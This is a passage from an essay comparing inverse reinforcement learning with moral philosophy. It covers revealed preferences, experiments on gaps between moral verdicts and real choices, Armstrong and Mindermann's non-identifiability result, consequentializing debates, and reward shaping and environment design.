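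| Choices depend on beliefs | Yes, unless the observer knows what the person believes about her situation |
| Choices depend on the menu | Yes, if each option has a fixed score. If every state has separate scores, the model fits but does not generalise |
| People act from commitment | Yes, if we read the reward function as a measure of welfare or as a moral principle |

How closely inferred preferences must match a person's real intentions depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that when engineers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to imitate a skill, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as they help the imitation. The match is crucial when the aim is to understand someone's motives, as it is when inferring moral principles.

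Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that an observer who is wrong about which options a person had can make catastrophic errors in inferring her rewards. For example, someone who never gives to charity may seem stingy to an observer who doesn't know that she has no money to give.

### Should a machine follow revealed preferences?

Correctly inferring what someone prefers doesn't settle whether anyone should act on that preference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers revealed preferences as a possible goal for AI systems. Such a system would observe people, work out what they are aiming for and help them achieve it. He grants that this approach uses accessible data and could help a system respond appropriately in real time. But he doubts that it could learn much about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies,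 and he sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what a machine should do.

Gabriel gives three reasons for doubt. People prefer things that harm them because they are ignorant, addicted or too focused on the present. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how others live. And people who have had few opportunities may come to want little. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone with a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person.

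A defender of IRL could answer the first point by improving the behavioural model. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 3 units of pleasure now and 5 units of harm a day later, and she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Today the harm counts for only 2.5, so she smokes. If she decides ten days ahead, the pleasure counts for 3/11, or 0.27, and the harm for 5/12, or 0.42, so she chooses not to smoke. Standard discounting can't produce this reversal, because the extra ten days would shrink both numbers by the same factor. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues, who in 2016 adapted IRL to people who discount in roughly this way. A model like theirs could recover the 3 and the 5, and a machine could then help her quit.

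But the machine would be favoring her plan over her craving. Most of us would approve, and she might too, though the model only describes how her choices change over time and provides no reason to give the earlier choice more authority.

Better modelling helps even less with the other two objections. If a man goes out of his way to hurt his neighbour, a reward function that puts a positive value on the neighbour's pain may describe him accurately. Gabriel considers replacing revealed preferences with the ones people would have if they were informed and rational. That would remove some mistakes, but it requires a further standard for correcting the observed preferences. A well-informed and rational man can also still be cruel if rationality only concerns the means to our ends.

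Gabriel concludes that AI systems should follow moral principles chosen by a process that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues moved further from preferences, proposing that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

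## How far do moral verdicts and actual choices come apart?

When someone keeps money she thinks she should have given up, her choice and her moral verdict give conflicting evidence about her values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually works from choices, while moral inquiry works mostly from verdicts. Even when the two agree, verdicts contain more information than choices.

### What a verdict adds to a choice

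Omar passes a burning house with two children inside. He can stay outside, bring out the child nearest the door and get a few bruises, or bring out both and suffer severe burns. He brings out one child. At least four moral views fit his choice.

| Omar's view | Staying outside | Saving one | Saving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Moderate | Wrong | Permissible | Beyond duty |
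| Lenient | Permissible | Beyond duty | Beyond duty |
| Protective, because his own children depend on him | Wrong | Required | Wrong |

An act is supererogatory, or beyond duty, if it is permissible and morally better than another permissible option. Omar condemns what he did if the demanding view is applied, but on the lenient view he did more than he had to.

If each of Omar's three possible acts is either wrong or permissible, and at least one is permissible, there are seven possible sets of verdicts. His choice rules out three of them if he never does what he thinks is wrong, but none if he sometimes does.

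Acts beyond duty don't fit the usual translation between moral verdicts and reward functions. Under that translation, an act is permissible if no alternative scores higher. On the moderate view, saving one child and saving both are both permissible, so they would have to get the same score, which wouldn't reflect that saving both is better. If saving both scored higher, saving one would be wrong.

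We could instead score the acts 0, 1 and 2 and permit anything that scores at least 1. That works for the moderate view, but not for a kind of case that the philosopher Joe Horton discussed in 2017. Suppose Omar would suffer the same severe burns whether he saved one child or both. Many people think that he may stay outside, but that if he goes in, he must save both. On this view, saving one is wrong even though it does more good than staying outside, which is permissible, so no minimum score for goodness gives the right verdicts. A reward function that gives −1 to saving one and 0 to the other two acts does match them, but it no longer ranks saving both above staying outside.

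### Imagined harm and real harm

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, a participant could pay up to £1 to weaken a shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random draw could multiply the remaining money by up to ten. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock, and watched what they took to be live video of the stranger's hand. They kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some money.

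Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said what they would do. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7 per cent said they would keep anything. An observer who relied on these answers would conclude that people will pay £18.47 to protect a stranger, but participants with real money paid £7.48. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the money and shocks were real.

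But FeldmanHall and colleagues also had 15 more people go through almost the whole procedure, including meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock, with imaginary money and shocks. This group kept about as much as the people in the real task. The gap apparently arose at least partly because a short description fails to convey how tempting the money is. The experiment also didn't collect moral verdicts, because it asked people what they would do. Someone could honestly predict that she would keep the money and still think it wrong.

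*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) examines a choice with no money at stake. Students saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16 per cent did not press the button. Of the 83 students who read a description instead, 34 per cent said they would not press it.

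People here were more willing to harm one to spare several when the choice seemed real than when they only imagined it. A Boltzmann model with the noise fixed at 1 would estimate the advantage of diverting the shock as 1.66 from the real choices and 0.66 from the imagined ones.

The students had also given graded moral verdicts by rating how morally appropriate such sacrifices were in ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted answers to the written mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 would mean no relationship) but did not significantly predict the real choice (odds ratio 1.35). However, students who approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and less discomfort about their real choice.

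Evans and Brandt challenged this result, pointing out that a significant relationship in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not amount to a significant difference between the groups. When they tested for a difference, they found no significant one. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted the point but replied that the study was too small for that test. Another weakness is that the students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure no shock would come, although the results were similar when the most sceptical students were excluded.

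*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* raises the more basic objection that calling one choice "consequentialist" and the other "deontological" presupposes the reasoning these labels are supposed to reveal. People may be readier to press a button simply because the situation is real. The paper also reports that five professional philosophers reviewed a widely used set of dilemmas and judged that fewer than half involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one.

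*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports a later experiment with people instead of mice. Its 794 participants decided whether two people would get a real, painful shock or a third person would get it instead. Participants' answers to written dilemmas moderately predicted their decisions. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

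Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Someone who chose at random, diverting the shock 79 per cent of the time, would also switch about a third of the time. An observer who saw only the choices could therefore take a concern for fairness to be random error, but the participants' explanations distinguish the two. Some participants also gave other reasons, such as that two people who suffer together at least have each other.

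### Doing what one judges unacceptable

Few of these experiments asked people for both a verdict and a choice about the same act. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) did so on paper in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*. They gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing someone to save others, and asked after each one whether the act was acceptable and whether the student would do it. Students judged the sacrifice acceptable 43 per cent of the time but said they would make it 51 per cent of the time, so in at least 8 per cent of cases they said they would do something they had just called unacceptable.

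When the victim was a parent, child or sibling, the gap was reversed. Students judged the sacrifice acceptable 38 per cent of the time but would make it only 30 per cent of the time. A student can consistently consider a sacrifice acceptable and still decline to make it. Students who would do something they judged unacceptable were not necessarily weak-willed either, because they may have thought both options were wrong and had to choose one. Tassy and colleagues didn't ask whether refusing was acceptable.

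In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. People who agree in their verdicts can therefore differ in their choices. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that overall comparisons between the two questions have given inconsistent results across the wider literature. The results are more consistent when researchers separate respect for moral norms, which affects judgments more than decisions, from a general reluctance to act, which affects decisions more.

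In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared people's moral verdicts with their choices when those choices had real consequences. First, 61 people chose between more money with more shocks for a stranger and less money with fewer shocks. At least a week later, the same people rated how blameworthy it was to take the more harmful option, without knowing that they were rating the choices they had faced themselves.

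The hypocrisy score multiplies a person's blame for each harmful choice by her own estimated probability of making it, then adds up the results. Anyone who assigns some blame to a choice and is at all likely to make it scores above zero, so the finding that 97 per cent of participants showed some hypocrisy means little. The differences between participants are more informative, because those with higher scores were less willing to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a stranger but about as willing as others to do it for themselves.

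An earlier analysis of the same choices found that people with higher scores felt more guilt and conflict while choosing. Contreras-Huerta and colleagues take this as a sign that some of them sincerely held the principle and failed to live up to it. The evidence is correlational. It also concerns blame for other people, so some participants may have had stricter standards for others than for themselves.

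### One pattern of choices, many sets of values

Leo repeatedly chooses between keeping a sum of money and giving it up to prevent a stranger from getting a shock. He keeps the money whenever it is more than 50p. If he always does what is best by his own values, a shock to a stranger matters half as much to him as a pound. But he may not always do that.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study an observer who knows everything a person would do but not how rational that person is. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns the person's reward function into a policy. The planner is what we have been calling the true behavioural model, and the observer has to infer it together with the reward function. Each of the four rows below pairs a planner with a reward function, and all four pairs predict exactly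 the same choices.

| How Leo turns values into choices | Value of £1 to him | Value of a shock to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| He does what is best by his values | 1 | −0.5 |
| Money in front of him counts three times as much as it should | 1 | −1.5 |
| He does what is worst by his values | −1 | 0.5 |
| He follows a fixed habit, whatever his values | 0 | 0 |

The first row describes a consistent man who cares little about strangers. The second describes a weak-willed man with better principles. By his values he should give up any sum below £1.50 to prevent a shock, but temptation triples the weight he gives the money, so he gives up only sums below 50p. The third row reverses both the planner and the values of the first, which leaves the choices the same.

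For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. More observation can't resolve this ambiguity, since the observer already knows every choice Leo would make. In Cao and colleagues' theorems, by contrast, the observer knew the behavioural model and could learn more by comparing people or environments.

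The mistake could be very harmful. A machine that acted on the third row would try to help Leo by taking his money and arranging more shocks. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about rationality, no policy is safe. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's conduct makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

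### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. They show that preferring the simplest description by this measure favours the wrong answers.

Any planner and reward function that fit Leo's conduct can be used to generate a full description of it, so together they can't be much simpler than the conduct itself. The fixed habit is almost as simple as the conduct, because it needs only the description of his conduct, an instruction to follow it whatever the rewards, and a reward of 0 for everything. The third row is about as simple as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. These results hold in any programming language that can express such basic steps briefly.

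The explanation we would accept as correct is probably longer, because it must also specify which of Leo's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so Leo's conduct alone is unlikely to imply a single account of his errors. Under a standard simplicity rule, each extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting probability. If the correct account needed only 20 more bits than the fixed habit, the habit would start out about a million times more probable.

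Nobody takes the third and fourth rows seriously as accounts of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about one another that they didn't learn from observation alone. One is presumably that people usually try to get what they want. That rules out the man who always does the worst thing by his own values. But we can't use it to tell whether Leo is weak-willed or consistently selfish, the difference that matters most in moral inquiry, because both are ordinary kinds of people.

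Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what Leo values is itself a fact about him.

### Can a person's own verdict settle the matter?

Suppose Leo keeps £1 and says afterwards that this was wrong. The weak-willed man in the second row would say so, because by his values preventing the shock was worth £1.50. The selfish man in the first row thinks he did nothing wrong, and would say that if he is honest. So it seems we can tell from Leo's verdict which of the two he is.

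But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to what Leo says as well. The selfish man might condemn his own choice to make a good impression. How much we can learn from the verdict depends on how likely we think this is. Suppose we start with even odds, and the weak-willed man would condemn the choice 95 per cent of the time. If the selfish man would do so 10 per cent of the time, then Leo is about 90 per cent likely to be weak-willed given his verdict, but only 61 per cent likely if the selfish man would do so 60 per cent of the time. Asking Leo again would add little, because someone who lies about this once will probably keep lying.

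Other evidence might help distinguish the first two rows. If Leo fears temptation, we would expect him to ask the experimenter to lock the money away before the next round, whereas a selfish man would have no reason to ask. Guilt would also be evidence against selfishness, and most people find it harder to fake than a statement. This evidence helps only because we have already set aside the stranger planners. If we allowed every possible planner, one of them would explain the request and the guilt too.

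We also have to assume more than honesty, because Leo might sincerely repeat a rule he was taught but never really accepted, or he might be wrong about himself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so they doubt that an observer can simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality.

Even if Leo's verdict is honest and stable, people can disagree about which of his responses expresses his values. Calling him weak-willed means treating his calm judgment as his principle and his behaviour under temptation as a lapse. Someone else could say that people discover what they really care about only when they have to give something up for it, and that Leo's talk is the less reliable guide. Most people favour the first reading when the speaker shows regret and tries to change, and the second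 when he does neither. That seems sensible, but it is a view about what it takes to hold a principle, which can't be established from Leo's choices or words.

### Small errors in the behavioural model

Suppose an observer accepts that Leo is weak-willed and only has to estimate how strongly temptation affects him. If money in front of him counts k times as much as it should, his conduct implies that a shock to the stranger matters to him 0.5k times as much as a pound. If k is 1.9, this weight is 0.95, so by his own values he is right to keep £1. If k is 2.1, it is 1.05, and he is wrong to keep it. An error of about 10 per cent in the behavioural model can therefore reverse the inferred verdict, even though the model predicts his choices perfectly with either value of k.

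A mistake about the discount factor γ can distort the inferred rewards even more. Ana's γ is 0.9, and helping her friend is worth 3 less to her than the concert, apart from its effects on trust. An observer who knew how much she values trust but assumed a γ of 0.95 would infer that helping is worth 8 less. One who assumed 0.7 would infer that she finds helping slightly more attractive in itself than the concert, which would suggest that she enjoys carrying boxes or values keeping her word.

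Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove every such error, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. They cite a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tried many models of human bias. Chan and colleagues confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves. That is encouraging for specific, well-understood biases. For example, researchers have already adapted IRL to people who avoid risk, whereas the usual models treat people as indifferent to risk.

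We could instead learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, inferring the behavioural model and the rewards in separate steps, and ran into serious practical difficulties. To learn how someone turns values into choices, we also need either to assume that she is close to rational or to have some cases in which we already know her values. To learn how temptation affects Leo, we would need cases in which we already knew what his principles required of him.

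## If two moral theories agree on every verdict, is anything left to find out?

Suppose we had someone's honest verdict on every possible case. We would know which acts she thinks are wrong, but perhaps not why. Philosophers disagree about whether two moral theories that match in every verdict can still be rivals. The fact that several reward functions fit all of her verdicts matters only if such theories can be rivals, because then even a complete record of her verdicts may not tell us which theory she holds.

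### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by two components. One specifies which properties of the options matter in each situation. The other ranks sets of those properties. An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every available alternative. For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts rank higher.

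Some properties of an option depend on the situation as well as the option itself. A vegetarian meal is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu, but whether it has the most calories depends on the other dishes. Whether taking an apple is polite also depends on how many are left.

Together, the two components determine a theory's verdicts, which Dietrich and List call its deontic content. Different components can lead to the same verdicts. One of Dietrich and List's examples is ethical egoism, the theory that people should do whatever is best for themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben are going on holiday together. The seaside would give Ana a welfare of 5 and Ben 2, while the mountains would give Ana 3 and Ben 9. Egoism requires Ana to pick the seaside if the choice is hers, and Ben to pick the mountains if it is his. Two versions of egoism explain these verdicts differently.

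| | Named-person version | Chooser version |
|---|---|---|
| What matters when Ana chooses | Ana's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| What matters when Ben chooses | Ben's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| Does what matters vary from person to person? | Yes | No |
| Do the relevant properties depend on who is choosing? | No | Yes |

On the named-person version, the seaside has the property "Ana's welfare is 5" whoever is choosing, but that property matters only when Ana chooses. On the chooser version, the same properties matter to everyone, but the seaside has the property "the chooser's welfare is 5" only when Ana chooses. Dietrich and List classify the named-person version as consequentialist, because only the outcomes' own properties matter, and the chooser version as non-consequentialist. No choice by Ana or Ben could reveal which version they accept.

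Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content" and compare it to underdetermination in science. They prove that if a theory in their framework makes different properties matter in different situations, some other theory gives the same verdicts while making the same properties matter everywhere. We can therefore never tell from verdicts alone whether what matters varies from one situation to another. Other differences between theories do affect the verdicts. For example, no theory that considers only the options' own properties can match the verdicts of the rule against taking the last apple, unless we redescribe the options.

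These results depend on which properties we allow. If "being this option in this situation" counts as a property, we can represent any set of verdicts, much as we could copy Vera's verdicts into a reward function. Dietrich and List therefore think we must first decide, at least provisionally, which properties could be reasons.

Egoism is a weak example of a hidden disagreement. If one person thinks Ana's welfare matters when Ana chooses, and another thinks the chooser's welfare matters, they seem to have the same idea in different words. A better example would need two explanations that can't both be true.

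### Rivals made to order

In *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of a book on underdetermination in ethics, Baumann (2025) finds better examples in consequentializing, which means restating a moral theory as a form of consequentialism. A successful restatement keeps the original theory's verdicts but gives a different reason why acts are right, which is that they bring about the best-ranked outcome. Baumann, who first defended this interpretation in 2019, concludes that the two theories are rivals and that our judgments about cases can't decide between them.

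The method also works in reverse. Sachs proposed copying a consequentialist theory's verdicts into a list of dos and don'ts, with an entry for each act. Such a list explains nothing and doesn't cover new cases, but Portmore described how a Kantian could explain the verdicts. The Kantian could hold that an act treats people as ends exactly when it takes equal account of each person's interest in the greatest total utility. This Kantian would agree with a utilitarian about every act, but would think that right acts are right because they treat people as ends, not because they produce the most welfare. Baumann considers this pair of theories harder to dismiss than a consequentialized theory and its original, because consequentializers use "consequence" in an unusually broad sense.

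Philosophers of science have similar recipes. André Kukla takes any scientific theory and constructs a rival to it. According to the rival, the original theory holds whenever somebody is observing something, and the universe follows other laws the rest of the time. No observation could distinguish the two. Critics reply that no scientist would take the rival seriously. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add that such theories are superfluous, because they predict nothing new, and parasitic, because they depend on the original theory for everything they explain.

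In 1974, Robert Nozick called a manoeuvre like consequentializing gimmicky. In the chapter *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann argues that this charge is weaker in ethics than in science. Kukla's rival scientific theories are bizarre, as Kukla admits, whereas consequentializers use ideas, such as agent-relative value, that philosophers had already defended for other reasons. Their theories aren't superfluous either, because they offer a new explanation, though no new verdicts.

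The charge of parasitism is harder to answer. Paul Hurley complained in 2013 that the ranking of outcomes in a consequentialized theory can be an "explanatory fifth wheel". We decide that Vera must not kill, rank the outcome in which she kills lower for that reason, and then cite the ranking to explain why she must not. Baumann replies that this is a fact about how we found the ranking, and that we could have reached it independently. Portmore, for example, recommends adjusting our judgments about outcomes and our judgments about acts until they fit together. This is a good defence of a ranking that people would find plausible after such reflection, but a ranking supported only by the verdicts we built it to match doesn't explain them.

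Baumann agrees that examples constructed without a recipe would be more persuasive, and offers Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* as one. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism support the same principles. On his account, the principles that everyone could rationally will are also the ones whose universal acceptance would make things go best, and the ones that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought this reconciled the three theories, but Baumann objects that they would still disagree about why the principles are correct. The example also depends on Parfit's argument that the theories agree, and many philosophers reject parts of that argument.

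Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, argues that if even our best moral theories have equally believable rivals that fit the same verdicts, we shouldn't believe any of them. One such case would matter more in ethics than in science, because a moral theory usually covers all of morality, while a theory in chemistry covers only part of science. On its own, the argument threatens only our theories, so we could still know that Vera must not kill the stranger without knowing what makes it wrong.

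The assumption that theories with the same verdicts are equally believable is weak, because one of them may make claims that are hard to accept in themselves. To match an absolute ban on lying, a consequentialized theory has to hold that a person's own lie today is infinitely worse, relative to her, than any number of lies by other people. Consequentializers respond that their theories keep the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do what is best. If either consideration affects a theory's credibility at all, agreement on verdicts doesn't make the theories equally credible.

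### One theory in two notations?

James Dreier thinks there is only one theory in these cases. If one person reports that a liquid is at 100 degrees Celsius and another reports that it is at 212 degrees Fahrenheit, they don't disagree, because they are describing the same temperature on different scales. Dreier holds that a non-consequentialist theory and its consequentialized counterpart are related in the same way. He defends what he calls the Extensionality Thesis, on which "nothing but extension matters in a moral view", where a theory's extension is its full set of verdicts.

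Dreier's best example concerns equality. Two people agree that producing equality helps make an act right. One thinks this is because equality is good, while the other thinks equality isn't good in itself. Equality affects their views about what people should do in the same way, so it is hard to see what they disagree about apart from the word "good". Dreier suspects that this holds generally, because our idea of a good outcome has too little content to separate it from the idea of an outcome we should choose.

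In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (not Mark Schroeder, who questioned agent-relative value) replies that many non-consequentialists do separate the two ideas. His example is a theory Nozick described, which tells people to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for others. Happiness comes in amounts, and we can trade one being's against another's, while the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. This difference gives people who accept the theory a principled reason to use "good" for happiness alone, so for them the best outcome is sometimes one they must not choose.

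Andrew Schroeder also points out that Dreier's argument conflicts with the most popular reason for consequentializing. If "good" just means "worthy of choice", then it is true by definition that doing what is best is always permissible, so this idea can't make consequentialism attractive. And if a theory and its restatement are the same theory, the restatement can't be an improvement.

Another argument for Dreier's view is that the theories agree in every possible case, which suggests that they refer to the same property in different words. If an act treats people as ends in exactly those possible cases where it has the best-ranked outcome, perhaps these are the same property. Baumann replies that explanation has a direction, which necessary agreement lacks. One theorist believes that the act is right because it treats someone as an end, and the other that it is right because of its outcome.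 Similarly, a polygon has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but these are still different properties.

Restating a moral theory can lose its explanation of a verdict, as Frances Kamm's account of constraints shows. Kamm holds that Vera must not kill the stranger because persons are inviolable, meaning that their status rules out treating them in certain ways. As Andrew Schroeder observes, Vera can violate the stranger, but nothing she does can affect whether the stranger is inviolable. A consequentialized version gives negative value to violations, which are events that Vera can cause or prevent. It reaches the same verdict but explains it by the badness of those events rather than by the stranger's status.

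Dreier would answer that we can restate the explanation too, by counting "Vera has violated an inviolable person" among the bad consequences. Baumann responds that this persuades only people who already accept the Extensionality Thesis, which Dreier supports with what he calls a suspicion and a hunch. Baumann prefers the view that the theories are rivals but does not rule out Dreier's. The answer may depend on which two theories we compare. The two versions of egoism look like one theory written in two ways, and so do the two views about equality. It is much less plausible that a Kantian and a utilitarian who agreed about every act would have no disagreement left.

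### Paying for coffee

In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley raises a different objection. He argues that the verdicts of standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories don't match those of their consequentialized versions. His example compares Parfit's vicious gangster, who pays for his coffee, with a virtuous customer who also pays. If we ask only whether each did what there was good reason to do, the verdicts are the same. But Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly, which requires doing it for the right reasons. Kant similarly distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. By these standards, only the virtuous customer acts as she should.

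Hurley argues that neither of the consequentializer's two possible responses succeeds. If the ranking of outcomes ignores people's reasons for acting, it gets some of the verdicts wrong. If it includes those reasons, it gets the verdicts right but merely reproduces the original theory, so the result isn't a substantive form of consequentialism.

Many philosophers would say that the gangster's payment is right and that only his character is bad, but Hurley insists that "acting justly" describes the action. If he is correct, the problem extends to reward functions. Both customers are in the same state and take the same action, so they get the same reward for paying. We could count "paying out of respect for the barista" as a separate action, but then an observer couldn't tell which action had occurred, as with the employer who fires a worker for his religion.

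### What one number leaves out

A reward function that matches all of a moral theory's verdicts about what to do may still leave out part of the theory, because it gives each action only one number. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) consider whether that number could stand for a reason for the action or an amount of goodness.

Either way, the number represents only one kind of consideration, while most choices involve several. Going for a run, for example, is uncomfortable but improves the runner's health. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons are just numbers we can always add up, because a promise and a harm seem to be different kinds of reasons.

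They illustrate this with someone who can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. She should obviously save the child, but the promise still matters, which explains why she feels she should apologise to her friend afterwards, even though she did the right thing. Suppose saving the child counts for 100 and breaking the promise for −5, so the rescue has a reward of 95. A rescue worth 95 that broke no promise would have the same reward, but she would have nothing to apologise for.

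Using a separate reward function for each value helps. A method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does this and ranks the values in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate functions but object to the fixed order, because although the child's welfare outweighs a promise here, a promise might outweigh someone's welfare in another situation.

Fixed weights raise a similar problem. Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if each property counts in the same direction whatever other properties are present, as it does in a weighted sum. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks reasons don't behave this way. Being illegal usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest the law. We could treat "illegal as a protest" as a new feature with its own weight. Dietrich and List show that some redefinition of this kind always works, though the resulting properties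 may be artificial.

The other mismatch is that rewards come in degrees and, according to Knoks and Slavkovik, wrongness doesn't. Following the philosopher Selim Berker, they contrast wrongness with goodness. One act can be slightly better than another, and an act can be neither good nor bad, but on their account every act is either right or wrong, and no act is slightly wrong. Talbot, who wants formal ethics to include degrees of wrongness, would disagree. On Knoks and Slavkovik's view, a reward can represent goodness but not wrongness, and an action is right because it belongs to the optimal policy. Carrying boxes had a lower immediate reward for Ana than the concert, but it was the right action by her own reward function because of what it led to.

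When one number represents both goodness and wrongness, it can hide the difference between them. Andrew Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor's secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. Many non-consequentialists think this is forbidden even though it has a better outcome than leaving the children unvaccinated. Suppose the vaccinations do 50 units of good and the constraint against deceiving the parents counts for −51, while leaving the children alone scores 0. The doctor's act then scores −1. Someone who gives slightly less to charity than she should might also score −1, because she does slightly less good. Both acts fall just short of being permissible, but only the doctor's makes things go better. Schroeder thinks better-but-wrong acts may call for different treatment when we decide whom to punish or forgive.

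He also gives an example of how a common format can influence decisions, even though it could in principle represent any view. Health economists can adjust their measures to reflect how fairly health is distributed, but the simplest measures just add up everyone's health. When Christopher Murray helped construct one such measure in the 1990s, he cited much evidence that most people care about distribution, but he left distribution out because the evidence about people's concerns conflicted and the basis for those concerns was contentious. The simple sum remained the default, and economists rarely depart from it in practice.

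### When two reward functions count as the same

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) commonly treat two reward functions as equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment. Potential shaping produces such pairs. Ana's original reward function gave 1 for each week in which her friend trusted her. With γ at 0.9 and potentials of 10 for "trusted" and 0 for "distrusted", the shaped function gives 0 for a week in which she keeps her friend's trust, −9 for one in which she loses it and 9 for one in which she regains it. Both functions make the same actions optimal, however easily people win or lose trust.

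The two functions give quite different accounts of why trust matters. Under the original function, trust is good for as long as it lasts, whereas under the shaped function only gaining or losing it counts. An engineer has no reason to choose between them, because a robot would behave the same way whichever one it maximised. The neighbour's question about whether Ana cared about trust or about promises was different, because a change in the chance of forgiveness could have settled it.

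The convention applies to ethics only if a moral theory has no content beyond its verdicts, which is Dreier's Extensionality Thesis. Reward functions require an even stronger premise, because an optimal policy shows only which actions are best. The philosophers who think Omar would go beyond his duty by saving both children could accept Dreier's thesis and still reject the stronger premise, since they distinguish between permissible acts.

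Dreier's position resembles instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory only has to fit the observations. Dietrich and List think anyone who attaches significance to moral reasons should reject it. Portmore rejects it even though he is a leading consequentializer, because he thinks moral theories are supposed to tell us what makes acts right. Kamm's explanation of constraints is also incompatible with the premise that only verdicts matter. Hurley could accept that premise and still reject the convention, because some of the verdicts he has in mind concern the agent's reasons, which optimal policies leave out.

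A designer who cares only about what a machine does can use the convention without accepting the premise. The reasons matter again if people expect the machine to justify its decisions. Knoks and Slavkovik consider "it maximized the reward" an uninformative answer, and the machine would give the same answer under any of the equivalent reward functions.

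## What evidence does moral inquiry have that inverse reinforcement learning lacks?

Philosophers usually invent revealing cases, such as that of Vera and the mafia, rather than wait for them to occur. They choose the details so that rival principles imply different verdicts. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a thought experiment is an environment that the questioner has chosen. Most IRL researchers take the environment as given, but some study how much more an observer could learn by choosing it.

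### Choosing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever y is on a shortest path to x. An observer can't tell which from this maze, but she can move the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, y must be rewarding, and the observer also learns something about how the two rewards compare.

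Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment can measure the reward for every state as precisely as she likes. They assume that the agent is optimal and that rewards depend only on states. The observer first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. For each other state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stops accepting the gamble once α exceeds 0.3, the state's reward is 0.7. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

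No experimenter could rearrange the world at will. A philosopher can do so in a thought experiment, but people may choose differently in real cases than they say they would in imagined ones.

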